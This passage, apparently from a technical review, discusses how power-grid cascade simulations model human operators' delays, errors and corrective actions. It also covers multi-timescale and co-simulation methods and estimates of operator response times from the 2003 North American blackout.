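1. With probability *p*₁, the operator disconnects the line, which protects it from damage but pushes its power onto other lines.
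2. With probability *p*₂, the operator misjudges the state of the line and does nothing, so the line heats up until it fails.
3. With probability *p*₃, the operator redispatches plants and sheds load.

The three probabilities add up to 1. A line that the operator disconnected needs no repair, whereas an overheated line is out of service for three hours plus a random time averaging five hours. If reconnecting a repaired line would cause an overload, the operator reconnects it anyway with probability *p*₄, or first redispatches and sheds load with probability *p*₅. Reconnecting too early can prolong the disruption. In one simulation, two lines failed again shortly after each return to service because the rest of the grid had not recovered.

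To compare responses, the researchers removed four high-voltage lines from a test grid with 100 nodes and about 2,000 megawatts of demand. This left four other lines loaded at 108 to 120 per cent of their ratings. The last column shows unserved energy, the energy customers wanted but did not receive, calculated as the load lost multiplied by the duration.

| Response | Load lost (MW) | Duration (hours) | Unserved energy (MWh) |
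|---|---|---|---|
| None | 974 | 21.3 | 20,700 |
| Load shedding only | 108 | 25.0 | 2,700 |
| Load shedding and redispatch | 73 | 25.0 | 1,800 |

Most of the benefit comes from acting at all. Adding redispatch saves only another 35 megawatts.

The operator acts immediately in the second and third rows. Anghel and colleagues mention random response times in their abstract, but their rule includes none. The omission is harmless in this example because the first overloaded lines drop out after 3.6 hours and demand stays constant until then, so an operator who took three hours would find the same solution. The omission would matter on a grid whose lines overheated within minutes, as in the earlier worked example.

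A second experiment varied the line loading at which the operator intervenes. The operator always redispatched generation and shed load, without delay or error, to keep lines below a chosen multiple of their ratings. With the limit set at the rating, the grid failed to serve an average of 0.35 megawatts over the simulated period. Lowering the limit to 90 per cent of the rating raised this to 10.7 megawatts, presumably because the operator shed load to relieve lines that were in no danger. With the highest limit, which let lines exceed their ratings, the average was 7.3 megawatts. The losses at these two limits were roughly 20 to 30 times the loss with the limit at the rating.

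Neither experiment mixes the three responses. The first compares them by using a single response in each run, and the second sets *p*₃ to 1. The published results therefore do not show how much damage an operator does by occasionally overlooking an overload, although measuring this was a main reason for building the model.

### A redispatch that takes one minute

Cascade research seldom studies delay in operator action, according to *Risk Assessment of Multi-timescale Cascading Outages based on Markovian Tree Search* (2016). Khazeiynasab and Qi include a fixed delay in *Resilience Analysis and Cascading Failure Modeling of Power Systems under Extreme Temperatures*, which simulates sudden hot weather on a test grid with 73 nodes and 8,550 megawatts of demand.

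Operators need 60 seconds for a redispatch. Because the simulation is event-driven, the redispatch takes effect only if no other event happens first. Automatic load shedding at a node with low voltage takes three seconds. A line slightly above its rating has about a 30 per cent chance of tripping, which rises to 100 per cent when the overload reaches half the rating. A line that is going to trip does so after 20 seconds at 50 per cent above its rating, and after proportionally longer at smaller overloads. If the line was not overloaded before, it trips after 100 seconds at 10 per cent above its rating and after 50 seconds at 20 per cent, so the operators can save it only if the overload is below about 17 per cent.

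The remedy is simpler than OPA's optimisation. The operators start with the worst overload and adjust the plants that affect it most. If a line carries 20 megawatts too much, and each megawatt cut at a certain plant takes 0.4 megawatts off the line, they cut that plant's output by 52.5 megawatts, which is the 50 needed plus a 5 per cent margin. They repeat the procedure until no overloads remain or they reach a set number of rounds. They do not shed load themselves.

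In one simulation, the temperature rises by 10 °C around two nodes and the first line trips after 991 seconds. Without operators, the grid loses 35 lines and 19 generators, and the voltage collapses after three and a half hours. With operators, some lines exceed their normal ratings after about two and a half hours, and the next line would trip 104.4 seconds later. Redispatch takes 60 seconds, so it finishes before that outage and stops the cascade.

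That success depends on an optimistically short delay, and redispatch would have failed if it had taken 45 seconds longer. An operator with the 10-minute median and σ of 0.6 from the earlier worked example would be fast enough in only 0.2 per cent of cases. Redispatch stopped the cascade but did not prevent all the damage, because the grid had already begun shedding load automatically.

The operators intervene so late because they compare each line's flow with its normal rating, even though hot weather lowers the power that the line can safely carry. In a second simulation, a line carries 498.5 megavolt-amperes, which is below its normal rating of 500 but above its hot-weather rating of 492.4. The operators see no overload, and the line trips after 798 seconds. If they had known the hot-weather rating, they would have had 13 minutes to complete a task that takes one minute.

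The next line trips 54 seconds later, just before a redispatch could finish. The operators clear a third overload, 975 seconds into the run, but the cascade resumes 24 minutes later when a generator that has been working too hard to support the voltage trips. The voltage eventually collapses. The rule covers only overloaded lines, so the operators do nothing about the generator during those 24 minutes.

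Khazeiynasab and Qi also ran 10,000 simulations for each of several rules. Redispatch reduced the number of line and generator outages. Redispatch based on hot-weather ratings reduced them much further because the operators had better information, even though they worked no faster.

The program may also understate what operators can do. It carries a line's accumulated overload from one event to the next, but the published steps don't do the same for a redispatch in progress. An operator interrupted after 55 seconds apparently has to start again, even if the same adjustment would still help.

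### Error probabilities that depend on the grid

In the model by Wang and colleagues, operators become more likely to make mistakes as the cascade grows. It is a Markov chain, like the awareness model described earlier, and each state has three parts: the number of failed lines (*F*), the operators' situation on a scale from 1 to 4 (*H*), and whether the cascade has stopped. At each step, the cascade either stops for good or takes out exactly one more line. The probability that it stops is

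*P*ₛₜₒₚ(*F*) × [1 − *b* × HEP(*H*)],

where HEP is the human error probability and *b* measures how much an error matters at that stage. The researchers estimated *P*ₛₜₒₚ from simulations in which operators always respond correctly. Their model thus starts from a perfect operator and lowers the chance of success.

The error probability comes from SPAR-H, an NRC method that multiplies a nominal probability by factors for the working conditions. Wang and colleagues use two of these factors, time and stress. The table gives their settings for a test grid with 118 nodes and 186 lines. The error probabilities are calculated from SPAR-H's nominal value for diagnosis, 1 per cent. The last column shows how much of the original stopping probability remains.

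| Level | Failed lines | Time (factor) | Stress (factor) | HEP | *b* | Remaining chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 5, all small | Extra (0.1) | Nominal (1) | 0.001 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 6–10, or a medium-sized line | Nominal (1) | High (2) | 0.02 | 2.5 | 95% |
| 3 | 11–50, or a large line | Barely enough (10) | Extreme (5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 4 | More than 50 | Too little | Not used | 1 | 0 | 100% |

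A large line has a capacity of at least 500 megawatts, and losing just one moves the operators straight to level 3. At level 4, errors no longer matter because the blackout has already happened.

Wang and colleagues gave *b* its highest value at level 1 because they consider early mistakes especially harmful. However, mistakes are so rare at that level that they lower the chance of stopping by only 1 per cent, and nearly all the effect of human error comes from level 3.

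The size of that effect depends on which SPAR-H nominal value is used, which the researchers do not specify. With the second value, 0.1 per cent for carrying out an action, the error probability at level 3 is 0.05 instead of 0.5, and 92.5 per cent of the chance of stopping remains instead of 25 per cent.

The choice of human-error value can greatly change the calculated risk of a large cascade. In one published scenario, demand is 75 per cent of generating capacity, operators cannot shed 30 per cent of the load, and relays may trip lines at 30 per cent below their capacity. The probability that the cascade stops, *P*ₛₜₒₚ, is then about 6 per cent per step between 11 and 50 failures. If operators make no errors, a cascade that has reached 11 failed lines has an 8 per cent probability of exceeding 50. Human error raises this to 10 per cent with the nominal value for actions and to 55 per cent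 with the value for diagnosis.

Wang and colleagues report how human error changes the distribution of blackout sizes, rather than an average. In this scenario, with perfect operators, the probability of a blackout falls exponentially with its size. With human error, the distribution has a power-law tail, so the probability falls much more slowly and very large blackouts are a serious risk.

Human error made this difference only under some conditions. When demand rose to 90 per cent of capacity, the power-law tail appeared even with perfect operators. When operators could shed almost all the load and relays tripped lines at loads closer to full capacity, the distribution stayed exponential at every demand level shown, despite human error. The researchers conclude that being able to shed more load can make up for some human error.

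The model does not track elapsed time. It classes operators as having "extra" or "barely enough" time based on the number and size of the failed lines, regardless of whether the failures took two hours or two minutes. It therefore cannot directly show what would happen if operators worked twice as fast. A modeller would have to decide which level to assign to the faster operators.

*Correlating Grid-operators' Performance with Cascading Failures in Smart-Grids* (Shuvro, Das and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, ties the operators' condition more closely to the grid. The error probability depends on the operators' training and experience as well as on the grid, and the three human factors vary continuously instead of in a few levels. To link these factors to the grid, the model matches two distributions, so that unusually bad grid states go with unusually high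 error probabilities. It then gives the probability of different blackout sizes over time after the first failure.

This matching assumes that the error probability never falls as more lines fail. Stress makes that plausible, but the 2003 blackout fits the assumption poorly because the Ohio operators made decisive mistakes when few lines had failed. Further failures can make a problem harder to overlook, and an operator who then recognises it may perform better.

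### Late, missing and harmful actions

In the models described so far, operator error mostly means failing to stop the cascade. Kamyab, Labeau and Henneaux (2024), in *Modeling manual corrective actions in probabilistic risk assessment of cascading outages*, also consider actions that worsen it. Their framework combines human reliability analysis with optimal power flow, a family of calculations that includes OPA's optimisation. Optimal power flow gives the correction that operators should make, and human reliability analysis gives the probability that they fail to make it. Kamyab and colleagues apply the framework to two standard test grids, the New England Test System and the Reliability Test System.

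Their comparison of perfect, imperfect and no manual action is useful because imperfect action can be worse than none. If operators act correctly with probability *p*_c, do nothing useful with probability *p*_m and do harm with probability *p*_h, the expected loss is

*L* = *p*_c *L*_c + *p*_m *L*_m + *p*_h *L*_h,

where each *L* on the right is the loss in that case. The four-line example from Anghel and colleagues supplies two of the losses, 73 megawatts for the correct action and 974 for none. Suppose that a harmful action would black out the whole grid and lose 2,000. An operator who misses the overloads 10 per cent of the time and otherwise acts correctly has an expected loss of 163 megawatts, more than twice that of a perfect operator. If the operator instead does harm 10 per cent of the time, the expected loss is 266 megawatts. Both are far better than never acting, and harmful actions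 would have to occur 47 per cent of the time to cancel the benefit.

Fewer errors are needed to cancel the benefit of intervening in a mild disturbance. If the grid would lose 100 megawatts without any action and 50 with the correct one, a harmful action that loses 2,000 cancels the benefit if operators take it 2.6 per cent of the time. Intervening would appear to be the better choice in both cases in a simulation with only perfect operators.

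A late operator action may amount to no action, or it may do harm. The operators have only lost time if another failure occurs before they act but changes the situation little. If that failure shifts power onto different lines, the correction they prepared may overload one of those lines.

In an October 2024 conference paper, Kamyab, Henneaux and Labeau extend the framework on the New England grid. They separate failures of diagnosis from failures of action and allow for a wider range of consequences, because recent blackouts have shown that improper actions can do several kinds of damage. The type of failure affects what a simulation should do next, since operators who misdiagnose the problem may adjust the wrong plants or see no need to act, while those who diagnose it correctly may still order too small a change.

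The conference paper also tests how sensitive the results are to the nominal probability of operator failure and to whether the grid can split into islands. In Wang and colleagues' model, switching between two nominal probabilities takes human error from hardly mattering to dominating the result. Islands can turn a limited overload into a large loss. In one run by Anghel and colleagues, the last remaining path to a region dropped out and the whole region lost power.

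### Delay, error and quality of action

The models differ in when operators act, how often they fail, and how good their actions are when they do not fail.

| Model | Delay | Error | Quality of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPA | None | None | Optimal, but ignores voltage |
| Anghel and colleagues | None | Set probability of overlooking an overload | Optimal redispatch and load shedding, or disconnection of the line |
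| Khazeiynasab and Qi | 60 seconds | No random errors, but operators use normal ratings in hot weather | Redispatch by simple ranking, without load shedding |
| Wang and colleagues | No clock; time pressure rises with the number and size of failed lines | Probability depends on time pressure and stress | Not modelled; errors lower the chance that the cascade stops |
| Shuvro and colleagues | Not a separate input | Probability depends on the grid, training and experience | Not modelled; errors change the course of the cascade |
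| Kamyab and colleagues | Operators may act too late | Failure probability from human reliability analysis | Perfect, imperfect or harmful |

A modeller could combine several of these features without building a full crew model. The program by Khazeiynasab and Qi already compares the time of a redispatch with the time of every other event, so it could draw the redispatch time from a lognormal distribution instead of using 60 seconds. A second random draw, with a probability that depends on the state of the grid, could decide whether the redispatch is correct, too small or harmful. Finding the numbers would be the difficult part, because SPAR-H's error probabilities come from a method for nuclear plants, and none of these models takes its delay from measurements of grid operators.

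## Running millisecond automation and minute-scale human action in one simulation

A grid simulator with realistic operator delays must represent both operator actions that take minutes and relay actions that take milliseconds. A fixed time step suits only one of these timescales. Simulating one hour in 1-millisecond steps takes 3.6 million steps, and 10,000 random runs take 36 billion. A computer running the simulation in real time would need 10,000 hours, or more than a year. With 1-minute steps, each run takes only 60 steps, but an entire fast cascade can occur between two of them. Henneaux and colleagues simulated a cascade on their test grid that lasted 3.9 seconds.

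One remedy is to vary the time step. In *Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems*, Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues (2014) describe COSMIC, a simulator that takes short steps while the grid is swinging and longer ones, up to a second, as it settles. At the longest step, an hour of simulated time takes 3,600 steps. Each new disturbance brings back the short steps, and they consider COSMIC too slow for many large statistical studies. Other programs split the cascade in two, simulate fast events between slow ones, or connect separate simulators.

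### Splitting the cascade in two

The two-level method of Henneaux and colleagues uses a different model for each phase. The slow model assumes that voltages and flows settle instantly after each failure, so it only has to follow line temperatures and the race between the operators and the next failure. The fast model follows voltages, currents and frequency, and holds temperatures constant because lines hardly warm up in a few seconds. A run proceeds as follows:

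1. The slow model draws the demand, the weather and the first failure at random.
2. It checks whether the grid is still electrically stable.
3. If so, the operators race the next failure, as described earlier. The run ends safely if they win or if nothing fails for 60 minutes. Otherwise the model adds the new failure and returns to step 2.
4. If the grid is unstable, the fast model takes over and simulates the relays until eight seconds pass without a new event.
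5. If load shedding has kept the grid running, the slow model should start again, because more lines may still fail.

The fast model needs so much computing that Henneaux and colleagues did not run it for every dangerous case. They grouped cases with the same sequence of failures into ten bands of total demand and analysed each band once. Two kinds of double line failure were almost equally frequent, at 1.29 and 1.24 per thousand years, so the slow model alone would have ranked them as equally dangerous, but the first caused a total blackout seven times as often.

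Losses can jump between neighbouring bands, and running one analysis per band cannot show at what demand the jump occurs. For the first kind of failure, the average loss rose from 289 megawatts in the third-lowest band to 1,155 in the next.

The simulation can also switch from the slow model to the fast one too late. Step 2 checks for voltage collapse, a large frequency deviation, generators falling out of step and currents above relay limits, but not for small oscillations that slowly grow. If such an oscillation made the grid unstable, the run would stay in the slow model, and the simulated operators could have minutes to act when the grid would really collapse in seconds.

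A simulation can switch back to the slow model too early. In an example from Song and colleagues, two lines fail on a grid of 39 nodes, and the grid swings for about 52 seconds before a relay trips the next line. Seven more events follow within a second. A rule that switches to the slow model after eight seconds without an event would have done so long before that trip, as if the swings were over.

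Real cascades can have even longer gaps. Henneaux and colleagues date the start of the fast cascade in the 2003 North American blackout to 4:05:55 pm. One high-voltage line tripped two seconds later, and the next tripped at 4:08:59. A modeller has to decide whether operators could have acted in those three minutes.

### Probabilistic dynamics

The mathematical basis for such models is the theory of probabilistic dynamics. It describes a grid by a discrete state *i*, meaning which components are connected, and a set of continuous variables *x*, such as temperatures and voltages. Within each state, *x* changes according to fixed equations. The grid leaves state *i* at a rate λᵢ(*x*) that depends on those variables, so a hotter line can have a higher failure rate. The probability that the grid is still in the same state after time *t* is

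*S*ᵢ(*t*) = exp[−∫₀ᵗ λᵢ(*x*(*s*)) d*s*].

Suppose the rate is 0.01 per minute for the first ten minutes, while a line warms up, and 0.1 per minute for the next ten. The integral is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the probability that nothing has changed after 20 minutes is 33 per cent.

The theory's main equation gives the probability of finding the grid in state *i* with values *x* at time *t*. It adds the probability that the grid started in that state and never left to the probability that it entered from another state and has stayed since. The formula above gives the probability of staying. Because a failure can happen at any moment, there are infinitely many possible histories, so programs estimate the result with Monte Carlo runs, dynamic event trees or a mixture of both.

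In the basic form of the theory, a relay acts the instant a reading crosses its set point. Real relays usually wait, so Henneaux and colleagues recommend an extended version for them. In this version, crossing the set point activates a "stimulus", which starts a delay, and the transition occurs when the delay ends. The relay cancels the action if the reading returns to normal during a deliberate delay, but the action goes ahead if the relay has already sent its order and the circuit breaker is opening. If something else fails while a delay is running, the delay continues from where it was.

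In a COSMIC test on a nine-node grid, the voltage at two neighbouring nodes fell below the limit for load shedding, and the relay at each node started a half-second countdown. The first relay to finish disconnected a quarter of the demand at its node. This raised the voltage at the other node, so the second relay reset its timer and shed no load. A model without delays would have cut demand at both nodes.

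The same scheme suits operators, with an alarm as the stimulus and the response time as the delay. Operators may drop a plan if the overload disappears, but an order that a power plant has already received still takes effect. Keeping the remaining delay also avoids the flaw in the hot-weather model described earlier, in which operators apparently have to restart a redispatch after every interruption.

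### Nesting fast events between slow ones

*Risk Assessment of Multi-timescale Cascading Outages based on Markovian Tree Search* summarises an earlier "quasi-dynamic" model by the same researchers, Yao, Huang and colleagues. The model sorts events into three timescales: seconds for relay trips and emergency load shedding, minutes for redispatch and random line failures, and hours for changes in demand over the day.

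After any change to the grid, the program simulates the relay actions that follow, one triggering the next, until they stop. These actions take almost no time on the slower clock, which the program then moves forward by an interval of several minutes. During that interval, operators may redispatch and more lines may fail. The program then updates demand for the time of day and begins the next interval. It therefore simulates in fine detail only just after the grid has changed.

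*Hybrid Cascading Outage Analysis of Extreme Events with Optimized Corrective Actions* (Vallem, Vyakaranam and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach. Its tool alternates between a dynamic simulation that includes protection systems and a steady-state calculation in which an optimisation represents the operators' corrective actions.

Nesting can lose the order of events within an interval. The quasi-dynamic model draws each line's failure independently, with probability 1 − e^(−λτ) for a failure rate λ and an interval τ. Suppose two lines each have a failure rate of 0.05 per minute and the interval is ten minutes. The model then gives each line a 39 per cent chance of failing, and a 15 per cent chance that both fail. But if losing one line quadruples the other's failure rate, the true probability of losing both within ten minutes is 40 per cent. The model misses most of this risk because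 it does not update the second line's failure rate until the interval ends.

The tree-search version allows at most one failure per interval. The probability that line *i* is the first to fail is

*P*ᵢ = (λᵢ / Λ) × (1 − e^(−Λτ)),

where Λ is the sum of all the lines' failure rates. In the example, each line has a 32 per cent chance of failing first, and neither fails in the other 37 per cent of cases. The program recalculates the flows before it draws the next failure. To leave room for several failures in the same period, Yao and colleagues divide the original interval by a number between three and five, so the greater accuracy costs more steps.

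### Co-simulation

Co-simulation runs separate simulators together while a coordinator keeps their clocks and data consistent. A modeller can connect an existing grid simulator to models of the communication network and the operators without rewriting any of them. *HELICS* (Hardy, Palmintier and colleagues, 2024) presents a widely applicable coordinator from three US national laboratories. *Interoperability of Electric Drive Models using HELICS* (2026) describes how each simulator, or "federate", connects to a software component called a core, and how the cores communicate through a broker.

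According to HELICS's *Timing Configuration*, a federate usually repeats four steps. It reads any new data, runs its calculation up to the present simulated time, sends out its results, and requests the next time it needs to run. It then waits until HELICS grants that time, or an earlier one if a message arrives first.

This arrangement suits an operator model, which has nothing to do until there is an alarm. Suppose the model has requested to be woken at the end of the simulation. At 10:00 the grid simulator reports an overloaded line, so HELICS wakes the operator model early. The model draws a response time of nine minutes, requests to be woken at 10:09, and then sends a redispatch order to the grid simulator. If a second alarm wakes it at 10:04, the modeller's rules determine whether the operator carries on or starts again.

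The operator model needs almost no computing during those nine minutes, but a grid simulator with 1-millisecond steps still takes 540,000 of them. Co-simulation keeps the two clocks consistent but doesn't reduce the grid simulator's computing time. To do that, the grid simulator itself must vary its step size or switch to a slow model.

The coordinator also has to deliver messages in the right order. HELICS is conservative, meaning it lets a federate advance only when no message from an earlier time can still arrive. Fujimoto describes the same guarantee in slides on the High Level Architecture (HLA), an older standard for linking simulators. The alternative is to let simulators run ahead and, if a message arrives from the past, roll back by restoring a saved state and repeating the calculation. Many simulators cannot roll back. HELICS allows jumps back in time only as a special case, and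 every federate must support them unless the modeller accepts some randomness and effects that precede their causes. In the version 2 documentation, *Federate Timing* lists a rollback setting but marks it "not used".

*Efficient Co-simulator Integration with Application to Smart Grids* (2026) compares several other coordinators. Some exchange data only at fixed times, which saves computing if the times are far apart but makes the results less precise. The GECO system puts all events into a single global queue, which keeps them in order but requires access to every simulator's internal events.

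### Rounding and simultaneous events

Even with a correct coordinator, a simulator's own time step can delay a message. In an example from HELICS, data arrive at 3.3 seconds, but the receiving federate runs only once a second and does not read them until 4 seconds. This 0.7-second delay hardly matters to an operator, but it is longer than the half-second delay of COSMIC's load-shedding relays.

Longer steps affect operators too. In the earlier worked example, a line at 120 per cent of its rating fails just before the nine-minute mark, and operators with a median response time of 10 minutes are late in 57 per cent of cases. If a program rounds every event up to the next full minute, the failure and any response between the eight- and nine-minute marks are recorded in the same step, so the program needs a rule for which comes first. The table shows the result of each rule if the first alarm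 coincides with the start of a step.

| Time step | Late, if the program handles the failure first | Late, if it handles the operators first |
|---|---|---|
| None (exact times) | 57% | 57% |
| 1 minute | 65% | 57% |
| 5 minutes | 88% | 50% |

With 5-minute steps, a program rule unrelated to operators changes their chance of being late by 38 percentage points. A modeller can detect this by reversing the rule or halving the step and checking whether the results change.

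The order of calculation can also make information out of date. In a HELICS example with 1-millisecond steps, a program that records results runs at the same simulated time as the grid simulator but stores the grid's previous values because the new ones are not yet available. If an operator's display had the same fault and updated once a minute, the operator would always see the grid as it was a minute ago. HELICS has a setting that makes a federate wait until the others have finished calculating for the current simulated time. Federates can also exchange values repeatedly at one simulated time before moving on.

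### Attaching a human model or a live operator

The simplest way to model an operator in HELICS is to delay a message. The HELICS documentation describes built-in filters that hold a message for a set or random time, so a filter on the operator's orders can represent a distribution of response times. Modeling an operator who drops a plan when the situation changes requires a separate federate with its own rules.

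That federate could contain a model of human thinking. *ATIM* (2026) uses ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition, to predict how long operators take to act in a digital nuclear control room. In the experiment, participants read a procedure, found the matching values on a screen and checked them, while the researchers recorded their mouse movements and response times. Operators in a cascade also have to diagnose the problem, and the simulation would need a separate estimate of how long that takes.

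A live operator can replace the model, but simulated time must then match real time. HELICS has a real-time setting that adds pauses when a federate runs too fast. If the federate falls behind by more than a set tolerance, 0.2 seconds by default, HELICS advances it anyway, and the same inputs may then produce different results. HELICS's *Asynchronous (non-blocking) Time Request* describes how a federate can also do other work while it waits for the next time, which could keep an operator's screen responsive.

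The computers must finish each step with time to spare. Crues and Dexter, in *A Discussion of Time Management Concepts and Time Constraint Equations*, give a NASA example in which a simulator has 25 milliseconds for each step. The calculation takes about 9 and coordination about 3, which leaves about 13. Simulators that all regulate a shared clock can advance only as fast as the slowest one, so a single detailed grid model can make the whole exercise too slow for a live participant.

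Recent studies with people in the loop are small. In *InSight-R* (2025), six graduate students in nuclear science carried out five tasks on a digital simulator of a nuclear plant. Each task had four to seven steps to follow in order. Sessions lasted about 20 to 40 minutes and produced around three hours of recordings. To create time pressure, the researchers promised a reward to the fastest participant. No student skipped a step, which the researchers attribute to a checking card the students used. The students' times would be a poor basis for simulating a cascade, because they were racing one another and already knew which procedure to follow.

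*Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) combines fast automation with a slower person more directly. One trained participant wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a group of simulated objects, while the program updated the objects' motion and the participant's commands 120 times a second. The data included an initial pause while the participant took in the target, which the researchers consider unlikely in real use because operators would choose their own targets. Operators in a cascade cannot choose what they respond to first, because the first alarm comes without warning.

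A simulation with a live operator has to run in real time, so 10,000 one-hour runs would take one operator almost five years at 40 hours a week. Operators also remember what they saw before a rollback, so a second attempt at the same cascade measures something different from the first. A more practical approach is to time live operators in a few dozen runs, fit a distribution to their response times, and use that distribution in thousands of faster runs without them.

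### Static and dynamic models disagree

Many cascade simulators avoid the problem of different speeds by leaving out fast electrical behaviour. These static models calculate a new steady state after each failure. Comparisons with dynamic models show that this omission can matter considerably.

Song and colleagues ran COSMIC and a static model on a Polish grid of 2,383 nodes, using the same 1,200 random pairs of initial line failures. The largest loss was 2,639 megawatts in the static model and 24,602 megawatts in COSMIC. COSMIC reached its maximum in 2.5 per cent of runs, and the static model did so in one run.

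Much of this difference may come from numerical failures. When COSMIC cannot solve its equations for part of the grid, it counts that part as blacked out. In one set of 1,200 runs, this happened to the whole grid 31 times, about as often as COSMIC reported its largest loss. These losses account for about 95 per cent of the average loss of 644 megawatts, so the average depends almost entirely on how the program treats failed calculations.

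When a static calculation finds no solution, the grid may be in real danger. Khodadadi Arpanahi and Capitanescu (2026), in *Advanced AC Power Flow-Based Cascading Outage Simulation Method to Address Voltage Issues*, say that voltage instability is the main reason one common type of static calculation fails this way. In the two-level method, such a failure is a reason to switch to the fast model, which seems better than immediately counting it as a blackout.

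Song and colleagues also compared which lines failed, using 336 pairs of initial failures already known to cause large cascades. They divided the number of lines that failed in both models by the number that failed in either. This ratio averaged 0.19, partly because the static model lost about 27 lines per cascade and COSMIC fewer than eight. For the first ten failures, it averaged 0.35, which means that two lists of ten lines would have about five in common. The researchers conclude from this that the models largely agree at this early stage.

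Dai and colleagues compared a static and a dynamic model on their 200-node grid and also found that the static model lost more lines, though it underestimated small losses of demand because it left out the brief frequency swings that trigger load shedding. The extra lines failed because the static model disconnected all overloaded lines at once. The dynamic model tripped the most heavily overloaded lines first, which gave redispatch and load shedding time to relieve the others. Adding a realistic response time to such a static model would therefore have little effect unless the modeller also gave each overloaded line its own time to failure.

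## Estimating human delays from incident timelines

Grid simulators lack measurements of how quickly real operators respond. Official reports on past failures could supply them, because they often give the times of events to the second and quote recorded telephone calls. To calculate a response time from a report, an analyst still has to decide which moment to measure from and how to treat cases where nobody responded.

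### From a record to a response time

The analyst begins by putting all events on one clock. Relays, computers, telephone recorders and handwritten logs each keep their own time. Suppose a relay records a voltage dip at 15:32, and in a call stamped 15:34 someone says the lights have just dipped. The telephone clock is probably about two minutes fast, so the analyst moves all its calls two minutes earlier. A two-minute error hardly matters for a delay of an hour but could ruin the measurement of a three-minute delay. Investigators may also revise official times. *How and Why the Blackout Began*, a chapter of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report on the 2003 North American blackout, updated the previously published times of some electrical events.

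The human delay starts at the first sign that the operators could have noticed and understood at the time. This sign may come long after the fault. If several signs are plausible, the analyst can calculate the delay from the earliest and from the latest to see how much the choice matters.

The analyst next separates the stages of the delay. A puzzled question to a colleague shows that an operator has noticed something, a correct description of the problem marks the end of diagnosis, and a change in the equipment marks the end of execution. Investigators rarely know exactly when an operator became aware of a problem. They may know only that the operator was unaware at one time and aware a few minutes later, which gives a lower and an upper limit for the delay.

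In some incidents, the system fails before anyone acts. The analyst then records how long the operators had gone without acting when it failed.

### Counting unfinished responses

Suppose operators acted after 6, 11 and 25 minutes in three incidents, and two other systems collapsed after 1.5 and 8 minutes, before anyone acted. The average of the three completed responses is 14 minutes. This is probably too short, because a collapse is more likely to cut off a slow response than a fast one. Counting the two collapse times as response times makes the error worse by lowering the average to 10.3 minutes.

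Statisticians call the two unfinished responses right-censored, meaning that only a lower limit is known. They fit a distribution by maximising the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under that distribution:

*L* = ∏ *f*(*t*ᵢ) × ∏ *S*(*c*ⱼ).

Here *f* is the probability density of the response time, the *t*ᵢ are the completed response times, and the *c*ⱼ are the times when the other systems collapsed. *S*(*c*) is the probability that a response takes longer than *c*. If an analyst knows only that a response took between *a* and *b* minutes, its factor is *S*(*a*) − *S*(*b*).

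For an exponential distribution with mean *m* and *d* completed responses, the formula becomes

*L*(*m*) = *m*^(−*d*) × exp[−(Σ*t*ᵢ + Σ*c*ⱼ) / *m*].

The likelihood is highest when *m* equals the total time divided by the number of completed responses. In the example, that is (42 + 9.5) / 3, or about 17 minutes. This estimate of the mean is imprecise because there are only five cases, and an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 7 to 83 minutes.

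The estimate also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A lognormal fitted to the same five cases has a median of 12.6 minutes and a mean of 14.8. The collapse at 1.5 minutes hardly affects this fit, because almost no operators would respond that quickly under the lognormal, compared with 8 per cent under the exponential fit.

Both fits assume that the time of collapse is unrelated to how long the operators would have taken to respond. If severe disturbances bring collapse sooner and also slow the response, as in the cascades described earlier, even the corrected estimate of the delay is too short.

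### The 2003 North American blackout

The alarm software at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility where the blackout began, stalled shortly after 14:14 on 14 August 2003. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the official investigation, the control system kept collecting valid measurements, but the operators got no warning that their alarms had stopped. The computer support staff received automatic pages when the main server failed at 14:41 and when its backup failed at 14:54. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not ask the operators whether the alarms worked.

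Three high-voltage lines then touched overgrown trees and tripped, at 15:05:41, 15:32:03 and 15:41:35. They were carrying 44, 88 and 93 per cent of their emergency ratings. None would have failed in a simulation where lines fail only from overheating.

At 15:42, an operator told the support staff that nothing seemed to be updating on the computers. This is the first evidence that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer fault. The measured delay depends on the starting point.

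| Possible first sign | Time | Minutes until 15:42 |
|---|---|---|
| Last valid alarm | 14:14 | 88 |
| Neighbouring utility AEP calls about a line that tripped and reconnected | 14:32 | 70 |
| First line drops out and stays out | 15:05 | 36 |
| Regional coordinator MISO calls about a possible overload | 15:36 | 6 |

The last valid alarm is a poor starting point for the delay, because a failed alarm system at first looks the same as one with nothing to report. The loss of the first line is also doubtful, since the operators received no alarm for it. The call at 14:32 is better, because AEP described an event that should have set off an alarm at FirstEnergy and had not. The operators discussed the discrepancy among themselves at 14:51 but did not pursue it. Measured from the call, detecting the computer fault took 70 minutes.

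The evidence on when operators noticed the alarm failure is not entirely consistent. An operator's log has a 14:14 entry about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. If the entry dates from 14:14, the operator noticed the failure at once and apparently told nobody. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) puts the time before operators suspected the failure at more than 90 minutes, slightly longer than the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's times imply.

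After the operators recognised the computer fault, they still had to work out what was happening on the grid. At about 15:45, after another call from AEP, they checked and found that the third line was out. They sent staff to substations over the next few minutes. A second attempt to restart the servers may have slowed their screens again. At times that afternoon, the screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. At 15:56 the operators still believed that the main problem was outside their own system.

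The operators neither redispatched power plants nor shed load before the fast cascade began at about 16:06. In a model of corrective action, their response time is therefore censored at about 60 minutes after the loss of the first line, twice the 30 minutes the rules allowed for restoring a secure state. The investigators' simulations indicate that shedding 500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have prevented the line failure that started the fast cascade.

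With the median of 10 minutes and σ of 0.6 used in the earlier worked example, only about one response in 700 would take an hour or longer. An hour without action is therefore strong evidence that this distribution does not describe a control room without working alarms, though it may suit operators who have them.

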